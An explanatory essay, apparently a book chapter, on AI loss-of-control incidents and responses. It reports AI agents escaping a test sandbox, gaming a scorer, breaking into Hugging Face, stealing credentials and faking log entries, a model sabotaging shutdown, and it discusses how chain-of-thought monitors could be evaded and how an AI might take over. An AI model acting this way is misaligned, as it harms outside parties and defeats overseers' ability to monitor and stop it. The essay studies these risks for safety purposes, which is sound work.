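All of this is easier if people notice the problem early and know who should act. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement about which AI abilities were dangerous or what the best warning signs were. Governments relied mostly on developers to test and monitor their own models, with limited checking by outsiders. Openly released models were even harder to monitor, because anyone could modify and run them. The report recommends shared criteria for detection, regular emergency drills, protection for whistleblowers and better tracking of computing power. It also asks governments to consider making developers report incidents.

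*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a warning system. It lists seven behaviours to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing goals that worked in training but cause harm elsewhere, and gradual drift from intended behaviour. As an example of self-preservation, it cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

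Their scale runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any of these behaviours, to level 5, where control has fundamentally broken down and harm is widespread. The behaviours appear only in research at level 1, but by level 3 they form consistent patterns across several systems in real use. The scale marks a point beyond which people can make systems safe again only by destructive means. The three researchers take no position on the current level, but they warn that by level 4 the dangerous systems may already be in wide use.

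A scale like this would work best for AIs that misbehave early and often. The level rises as people observe more incidents, so an AI that behaved well until it was ready to attack wouldn't raise it. Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say testing before release won't be enough for the next generation of models and call for continuous monitoring afterwards.

Some governments have begun to prepare. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classes AI security incidents with natural disasters and other national emergencies. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, drafted a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in 2024 and issued it in September 2025. Its title suggests that it covers the security of commercial services, a broader and more ordinary subject than fighting an AI that resists.

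*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that in the United States, loss of control features in California's SB 53 and in a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025. According to Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues, it treats loss of control as a risk the Department of Energy may have to evaluate. Evaluation is useful, but it doesn't settle who may order a data centre to disconnect or how officials would reach the owners of a million robots. The think tank CNAS (2025) found a similar gap in the federal government's AI Action Plan, which it called a high-level blueprint that left questions about implementation and legal authority open. Delays over authority would do the most harm just after an escape, when disconnecting one building might still be enough.

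## What do the incidents of 2026 show about detection and containment?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into another company's computers. People stopped them within days, and the agents were far less powerful than those in RAND's exercise. Both companies and a group of outside researchers have published accounts, so we can see how long people took to notice what the agents were doing and how well they stopped it.

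### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not meant to involve it. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is publicly available. The other, an internal-only research model, carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

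Each agent in the test was supposed to work alone and without the internet. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. On 8 July, agents began leaving each other messages on a shared service for installing software, and they also reached the internet.

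Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its dataset servers, collected passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories. They went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which used the message board. Those 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began took part.

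According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's timeline runs from the first action on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The company recovered about 17,600 actions from those four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute.

### What were the agents after?

Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got them. They hoped to find something at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer. The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents'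 attempts.

Hugging Face offered a simpler explanation, concluding that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Many agents probably had both aims, since old solutions might also reveal how the scorer judged them. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody has found evidence that they were seeking lasting control.

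They still gathered a good deal of power along the way. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed an interest in obtaining passwords or shared infrastructure. This is a more realistic example of instrumental convergence than OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, because the agents acted on real computers and wrote down their reasons. This behavior doesn't require much foresight, though. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that the agents tried this more often as training went on.

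Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and a third stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered reporting the others to a human, and none did.

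Karnofsky's argument that AIs could win by numbers depends on their ability to coordinate, and the agents coordinated quickly. More than 50 joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test, because the results might help the others. They also made mistakes. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and another accidentally impersonated a different agent and triggered something nobody had wanted.

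About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of the research model, which OpenAI had trained to collaborate. The case is therefore good evidence that copies of one system can organise themselves without permission. It is much weaker evidence for Finnveden's expectation that misaligned AIs with different goals would cooperate against people, because these agents were all trying to beat the same scorer.

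### How long did people take to notice?

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack.

| What the agents did | Began | OpenAI noticed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left each other messages during training | 12 May | About 26 May | OpenAI took the shared service offline on 5 July |
| Took administrator control of the shared service | 26 June | Alarm on 27 June, full extent on 5 July | OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July |
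| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face cut network access on 13 July |
| Spread through OpenAI's own servers | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI began shutting down the test that day |

Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security alarm went off. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test and found the agents using the shared service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service. Staff investigated on 5 July and discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it.

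OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Its incident-response leaders still didn't realise that the agents had been communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs during this period and failed to act on others.

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff examined files that the agents had stored with another company only after a new alarm on 19 July, and found Hugging Face passwords among them. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the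 passwords because of the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

This delay is striking because the agents were hardly trying to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that they often planned to deceive the scorer or avoid automatic security checks, but rarely wrote about avoiding human attention. They wrote their plans in their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed, which uses AI to read that text, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

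OpenAI's estimate is plausible, because the evidence was there and nobody was reading enough of it. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, so the monitoring might do less well on a different kind of attack. It would also do less well against an AI that kept its plans out of its written reasoning. At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained faked entries. The faked entries were all small, obvious tests, though the investigators couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones.

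In the earlier model of a hidden AI, discovery would end its plans, but OpenAI's staff discovered parts of the problem several times without realising how serious it was. A patient AI like the one Yudkowsky describes would leave fewer clues, so the weeks of delay in this case are probably a poor guide to how long it could stay hidden. Some of that delay still seems to have been avoidable. Reading more of the agents' reasoning and giving staff clearer rules for stopping a test would take much less time than building a factory or passing a law.

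OpenAI may not be the only company with this problem. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of agents from other companies setting up unauthorised message boards.

#### AI on the defenders' side

Hugging Face responded quickly in large part because it used AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorting through the company's security data helped reveal the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. This supports Buterin's view that defence can speed up along with attack.

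Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models for that analysis, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own machines, and now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. A defender who starts looking during an attack might lose several hours, and these agents needed less than 13 hours to get administrator access to several groups of machines.

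### Did shutting the agents down work?

OpenAI eventually shut the agents down without the desperate measures that Vermeer considered. It began stopping the test on 19 July and had blocked it completely by the next day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and other models derived from it. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to copy their weights to outside computers. The agents used other companies' services to store files and run commands, but the models ran on OpenAI's machines, which OpenAI could turn off.

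Even under these favourable conditions, containment failed more than once. After OpenAI rebuilt the shared service on 6 July, agents were back on the internet within two days. OpenAI notes that the research model was being trained while agents could use the earlier message board, and thinks this training probably made the idea of a new board more obvious to it. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. By 23 July, staff had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

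Gruetzemacher's distinction between containing an AI and removing it matters even inside a single company. OpenAI had full legal control of its computers and still needed more than a week to find every version of the model. People looking for copies on strangers' computers would not have that control.

The speed of the response matters too. On 19 July, OpenAI's alarm went off at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the test until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets and took full control of one of the company's servers. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

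A one-hour response is quick enough for the agents of July 2026, which needed most of 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face. If later agents did the same work ten times as fast, they would need about 78 minutes, which would leave very little time to spare. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the alarm. This would help with fast agents if they couldn't interfere with it.

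The attack had also begun to fade before Hugging Face cut the agents off. Many agents stopped running on 12 July, including all the central coordinators the investigators identified. The investigators don't know why they stopped at once, but the agents knew that each had a limited budget for its task, and some used what remained of theirs to help others. An AI that wanted lasting power might have used its access to Hugging Face to secure computers for itself instead of looking for clues about a test.

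So the incident is much better evidence about detection than about whether people could win a confrontation. These agents could break into a well-defended company, but they weren't trying to survive or to harm anyone who might stop them, and they didn't know that OpenAI's staff were about to shut them down. We can't infer from this case how people would fare against a far more capable AI that expected their response and had prepared for it.

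### Was it a warning?

A slow takeoff might bring early, failed attempts to seize power, which could lead people to prepare. The Hugging Face attack wasn't such an attempt, but it could have a similar effect. Writing in Planned Obsolescence about the investigation, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one we get.

A warning helps only if people act on it. The signs OpenAI's staff saw in May didn't stop the agents from using the shared service. The alarm in June led to an investigation but no pause. When staff discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over the service, testing stopped for only about two days. OpenAI stopped training the research model only after its agents had broken into another company and spread through OpenAI's own servers. Each earlier sign had an ordinary explanation, since agents often cheat on tests and software services often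 fail. This fits Christiano's worry that people may get a warning and not use it.

OpenAI's response after 20 July was much stronger. It halted work on the research model, locked away the model's weights and cut off most of its test environment's internet access. It intends to monitor the reasoning of every model it connects to tools, and to decide in advance who may stop a test. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI itself judged them sufficient. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to assess the company's safeguards, its earlier response or its plans.

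Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The investigators say the formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later. They therefore couldn't examine how the behaviour had developed in training or what happened on OpenAI's servers on 19 July. They do credit OpenAI with sharing over a thousand full records and inviting them back twice when they found gaps.

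The investigators had six days on site and far more text than people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. The same model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that took them some time to notice, and it tended to accept the attacking agents' view of what they were doing. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. If people have to use AI to find out what other AIs did, they may learn less from an incident than they think.

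METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In a fast takeoff, developers might replace the model several times before anyone publishes the findings.

Developers could also take too much comfort from the remedies. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its models were over a hundred times less likely to attack computers outside their task when they had the instructions and software its products normally use. This is encouraging about agents like these, which mostly did whatever seemed likely to pass the test, but a patient misaligned AI would probably produce the same result.

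## Can safety rely on winning a confrontation?

People stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but those agents weren't trying to survive. A plan that relied on winning a confrontation would have to work against an AI that resisted and might have chosen when to start it. Some researchers think that no such plan can work, and that people must therefore make an AI safe before it becomes powerful or not build it at all. Others hope to improve people's odds by strengthening the world's defences, or want governments to stop dangerous projects early. A plan for winning a confrontation also wouldn't help if people lost control without one.

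### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave their answer in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene soon. The claim applies to any superintelligence that a company or group builds with "anything remotely like current techniques", a condition quoted in *IABIED Book Review*.

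Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future at the point when AI becomes able to kill everyone. Until then, engineers can test a safety measure, watch it fail and try another. After that point, the AI must never try to kill people, because it would succeed. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that success in the earlier tests may mean little, because an AI that people can safely test doesn't see killing everyone as a realistic option, while the later AI does. MIRI compares this to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. Engineers have built space probes that worked the first time in conditions nobody could fully reproduce on Earth, but they had a solid understanding of what they were building. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers have nothing close to that understanding.

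MIRI expects the AI to win, arguing that it would be at least as capable as a small country of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people do. They would do nearly 200 years of thinking every week. Their experiments wouldn't speed up as much, so MIRI expects such an AI to favour tiny machines and engineered microbes, which it could test and multiply quickly. The AI could also prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to succeed.

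All this describes an AI that is already far ahead. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments for AI risk assume AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI's decision about whether to try is much more complicated. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a reader with a background in social science and national security, asks why there should be no intermediate period when an AI might be able to kill everyone but might also lose. One of the reviewer's examples is an AI with roughly human ability but superhuman hacking skill, whose attempt to set off a nuclear war with false radar warnings might or might not work.

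MIRI expects AI to pass through that range quickly. Its main example is Go, where programs went from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one within about a year. Critics reply that Go is unusual, and that AI has spent years between ordinary and top human ability in programming, mathematics and essay writing. In a debate with MIRI's staff, one critic guessed that three years with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. MIRI's side replied that people who plan to use such a period are too confident about what it would be like.

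Yudkowsky doesn't think a longer intermediate period would remove the problem. He imagines a city that raises a dragon. Whether the dragon matures in a day or in ten years, people will eventually have to apply what they learned from a harmless baby to an adult that could burn the city down. He supposes that two dozen things change between AI that people can safely test and AI that could kill them. Careful researchers might notice early signs of twelve and foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. If each surprise had an independent 50 per cent chance of being harmless, all six would be harmless less than 2 per cent of the time. If each had a 95 per cent chance, that would rise to about 74 per cent. We can't tell from the dragon analogy which of these is closer to the truth.

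One of Yudkowsky's critics observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too, so a change of conditions doesn't by itself make failure likely. The danger is greatest if the AI behaves well in tests because it would lose a fight. If it isn't hiding anything, experience with weaker systems should be a much better guide to stronger ones.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, makes a related objection in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He is sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with today's methods, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But by the time anyone builds one, researchers may have had years of practice with AIs far more powerful than current ones, and he thinks the book barely discusses whether this would help. He would put most of the effort into using those years. A reader replied that this plan means expecting the field to go from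 alchemy to a first-try moon landing in about three years, with AI's help. Shlegeris thinks it is unclear whether people will survive, and that we should demand that developers keep the probability of extinction extremely low.

### Making a takeover harder

People can gain from better defences without being certain of winning. Many measures, including Buterin's air filters and secure software, would raise the capability an AI needs for a takeover. Advocates call this strategy hardening.

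Researchers at RAND have proposed that practical safeguards could protect computers and essential services even from a superintelligence. These include disconnecting important computers from every network, blocking radio signals, limiting how much data can pass in or out, and encrypting data. Greater intelligence may be of little use against some of these safeguards, since even a superintelligence can't read data that never reaches it.

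People are a weaker barrier, because an AI could persuade or trick them. More than a decade ago, Yudkowsky ran experiments in which he played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and he often succeeded. The RAND researchers would require several people to act together to bypass a safeguard. If an AI had a 20 per cent chance of persuading each of five people independently, it would persuade all five about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if a single forged order would convince all of them, the AI's chance would stay at 20 per cent.

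Hardening works no matter who built the attacker. It would help against a stolen model, an openly released one stripped of its safeguards, or a government using an obedient AI to attack its neighbours. Making one company's AI trustworthy wouldn't protect people from any of these.

Critics of the RAND proposal point out that human attackers have already beaten several of the safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, for example, damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that wasn't connected to the internet. Defenders would also have to protect weapons stores, laboratories, water supplies, nuclear power stations and self-driving cars in many countries, because an AI might use any of them to kill 1 per cent of the world's population and frighten the rest into surrender. Most governments aren't yet convinced that this protection is necessary.

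Hardening delays an AI's ability to win for longer when takeoff is slow. Suppose it quadruples the capability an AI needs to win. The AI would need another year if its capability doubles every six months, but only another four weeks if it doubles every two weeks. In the earlier model of a hidden AI, hardening slows the rise in the AI's chance of winning, so people are more likely to discover the AI before it attacks. But many of these defences take years to install, so a government that waited for a fast takeoff to begin would gain almost nothing from them.

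A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* adds that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology. By the time small groups can build very capable AI, the world will probably be full of other capable AIs with an interest in stopping them. This is a good reason to worry less about AIs built later, but it offers no protection from the first capable AIs, which might by then be running much of the world.

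Some developers also plan to constrain AIs they don't trust during the intermediate period, so they can use the AIs' work without giving them a chance to do serious harm.

### Stopping dangerous projects early

An AI is easiest to stop while it is still in training and depends on a few large buildings. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will want to stop one another's AI projects at this stage.

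If a state loses control of a superintelligence, its rivals suffer too. If it keeps control, it might gain what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", complete dominance over the others. It could do this by locating all their nuclear submarines, for example, or by building a missile defence that left them unable to strike back. Either outcome gives the rivals a reason to sabotage the project beforehand. They could use secret cyberattacks to spoil a training run, or bomb the data centre.

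Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is meant to deter nuclear war. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because sabotage is fairly easy. To keep the situation stable, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. They also want governments to track advanced chips to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

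MAIM is attractive because nobody has to defeat a superintelligence, but nuclear deterrence is a doubtful model for it. In nuclear deterrence, a country can usually detect incoming missiles, and it threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, it would have to act before any attack, based on a guess about how close a rival's software was to superintelligence. A wrong guess could start a war over an ordinary product. In a fast takeoff, the decisive progress might take only weeks and be over before spies reported it. A government could also protect its chips by spreading them across many sites or putting them underground. A nuclear power might answer the bombing of its data centres with a strike of its own.

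Sabotage also leaves the rival's researchers with everything they have learned. If each attack delayed a project by six months, a country would have to keep attacking for as long as it wanted to hold the project back.

States might negotiate instead. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that when one actor approaches a decisive advantage, others will feel pressure to make a deal or issue threats while they still can. It adds that AIs a leader already trusts could draft such a deal and perhaps enforce it. That would help with the problem of broken promises if the AIs deserved the trust, but otherwise the result could resemble the one in AI 2027, where the American and Chinese AIs arranged a shared successor that served their own goals.

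MIRI wants states to halt advanced AI development together. It proposes that they first build an "off switch", which would mean identifying who is doing the work, tracking the chips, confining the work to a few monitored sites and deciding how to order a shutdown. Shlegeris reports that the book calls for restricting groups of perhaps as few as eight chips, and he doubts this is a good policy to push for.

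The semi-outsider reviewer thinks a treaty couldn't achieve what Yudkowsky and Soares ask of it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which a United Nations agency would have supervised all nuclear projects and the Americans would have destroyed their own bombs. The plan failed, and the reviewer thinks circumstances were much more favourable then than they are now. A reader replied that an AI treaty could be fairly simple. The United States, China and perhaps Russia would agree to bomb any data centre they couldn't monitor. That is close to MAIM, except that the great powers would make the threat jointly and would know what triggered it.

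AI companies can also slow down without waiting for governments, as OpenAI did when it stopped training its research model in July 2026. But a company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

### Losing control without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI attacking them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people some influence over both. If AIs do most of the work and fill the armed forces, officials and managers will have less reason to care what people want. This could happen without any AI planning it. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and the companies that grow richest can then lobby for laws that suit them. People might see this happening but no longer have enough influence to change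 it.

Humans could respond earlier, while they still had leverage, by training rival AIs that did the same work without gaining power for themselves. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, expects people to try this at first. But he doubts that perfectly obedient AI is possible, and he thinks most people will come to accept slightly power-seeking systems because the benefits are so large. AIs would eventually gain legal rights, and people would lose influence to them much as older generations lose influence to younger ones. Barnett is willing to speed up the arrival of such AIs.

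Barnett considers a peaceful transfer of power of this kind much more likely than a war. Goldstein developed his analysis of war partly in response to an online discussion between Barnett and another writer, Wei Dai, but Barnett is more hopeful that the damage from fighting would deter it. He argues that even an AI that could conquer the world would have to consider whether it would gain more from conquest than from growing rich legally. He also notes that a single person, company or country rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the wealth or power among its kind. AIs could exceed that share by acting as one, but he expects their ability to coordinate to improve gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond. He has put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 per cent.

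His critics answer that he compares people with other people, and that among biological species, one does hold nearly all the power. They also doubt that the losses from a war would deter an AI with large ambitions. If it planned to build on other planets for millions of years, a 50-year delay might hardly matter to it.

Peace might also leave people with too little to live on. In the bargaining model, people can't demand more from the AI than it would lose in a war. Barnett has suggested that people could still be well off with perhaps 0.01 per cent of all resources. That might be enough in a civilisation that spanned many stars, but the AI would begin on Earth, where 8 billion people at Bangladesh's population density would need about 4 per cent of the land, or 400 times that share.

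A rapid transfer would be harder to keep peaceful than a slow one. Suppose AIs came to own 95 per cent of the world's capital within a few years but had no political rights. Human governments would be tempted to tax or confiscate it, and AIs that foresaw this would have a reason to act first. Barnett accepts that this is a problem but hopes that flexible institutions could bring AIs into the legal system early enough to prevent it.

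In a confrontation, some people might side with the AI. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to make itself indispensable if it can't stay hidden. By then many people might depend on it for their income or medical treatment, and others might regard it as a friend or believe it had a right to exist. A government that wanted to shut it down would have to overcome their opposition and might lose an election over the question, in which case the AI would have won without using weapons. Shlegeris thinks it plausible that people will hand over control, deliberately or not, to AIs much less capable than the superintelligence in the book.

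### Winning more than once

People who defeated one misaligned AI might have to fight another, because other developers would still have chips and know how to train AI, and their next system might be more capable. If people had a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten independent contests, their chance of winning all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of winning all ten, they would need an almost 99 per cent chance in each.

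The odds would probably change from one contest to the next. People would learn from each victory, but the AIs would improve too. In every case in the table, people have a 10 per cent chance of losing the first contest.

| Chance of losing after each victory | Chance of winning the first five | Chance of winning all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 59% | 35% |
| Falls by half | 82% | 81% |
| Rises by a quarter | 40% | 1% |

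If people have a 10 per cent chance of losing the first contest with a misaligned AI, and that chance halves each time, they have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving an endless series of contests, with nearly all the danger in the first few. If the chance instead rises by a quarter each time, they are likely to lose within the first five. Repeated contests are therefore fatal only when people fail to learn fast enough. A fast takeoff makes that more likely, because the next AI could arrive before people have understood the last one.

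The semi-outsider reviewer expects that winning a war with an AI would convince people the danger was real, and that governments might then find the will to stop further development. Readers replied that the tools that defeated an AI of roughly human ability might not work on a much more intelligent one, and that a victory wouldn't show anyone how to build an AI that didn't want to fight. Both sides could be right, since the reviewer is talking about whether people would stop developing AI and the readers about whether they could safely continue.

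Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would draw the right lesson. In *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they compare AI companies with NASA after the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire to its probable causes, and six of their seven later attempts to land astronauts on the Moon succeeded. AI developers can't trace bad behaviour to its source, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

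Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence's attack wouldn't fail, so a failed attack would also have to come from a fairly weak AI. Companies might then say that the AI misbehaved because it wasn't clever enough, and that the solution is to build a cleverer one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says that many people today are waiting for more evidence of the danger, partly because AI has so far done much less harm than the warnings describe.

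Past disasters offer some support for this pessimism. Experts had warned for years about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and researchers still dispute whether a laboratory accident caused the COVID-19 pandemic, but that possibility hasn't led to a worldwide ban on the experiments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials already wanted to do this and used the opportunity. They conclude that a disaster is most likely to halt AI development if people in government have already prepared for a halt.

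### What would end the series

A victory would be final only if it prevented the next contest. Even if people deleted every copy of the defeated AI, its developers or their competitors could train another. To prevent that, somebody would have to control the chips and data centres in every country that had them until people knew how to build a stronger AI safely. MIRI thinks that might take several generations of researchers.

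The restrictions would have to become tighter over that time. Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips today and that better methods halve the number every year. After ten years about 100 chips would be enough, and after 14 years about six. Inspectors would start by monitoring huge data centers and end up having to search offices and spare rooms. Governments could slow this down by also restricting research into better methods, but ideas are much harder to inspect than hardware.

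People might instead win with the help of an AI they trusted, then let it guard them against other AIs. If it did this well, they wouldn't need a ban lasting generations. But it would have to be stronger than any AI that might challenge it, and people couldn't be sure of stopping it if they had misjudged its goals. They would have to get its goals right on the first attempt, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky and Soares started from.

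How people won would affect what they could do next. If they had shut down power grids and networks to stop the AI, they might struggle to feed themselves, let alone inspect each other's data centres. If one country had won with its own AI, it would be well placed to enforce a ban on everyone else, but it would have very little reason to give up the AI that had saved it.
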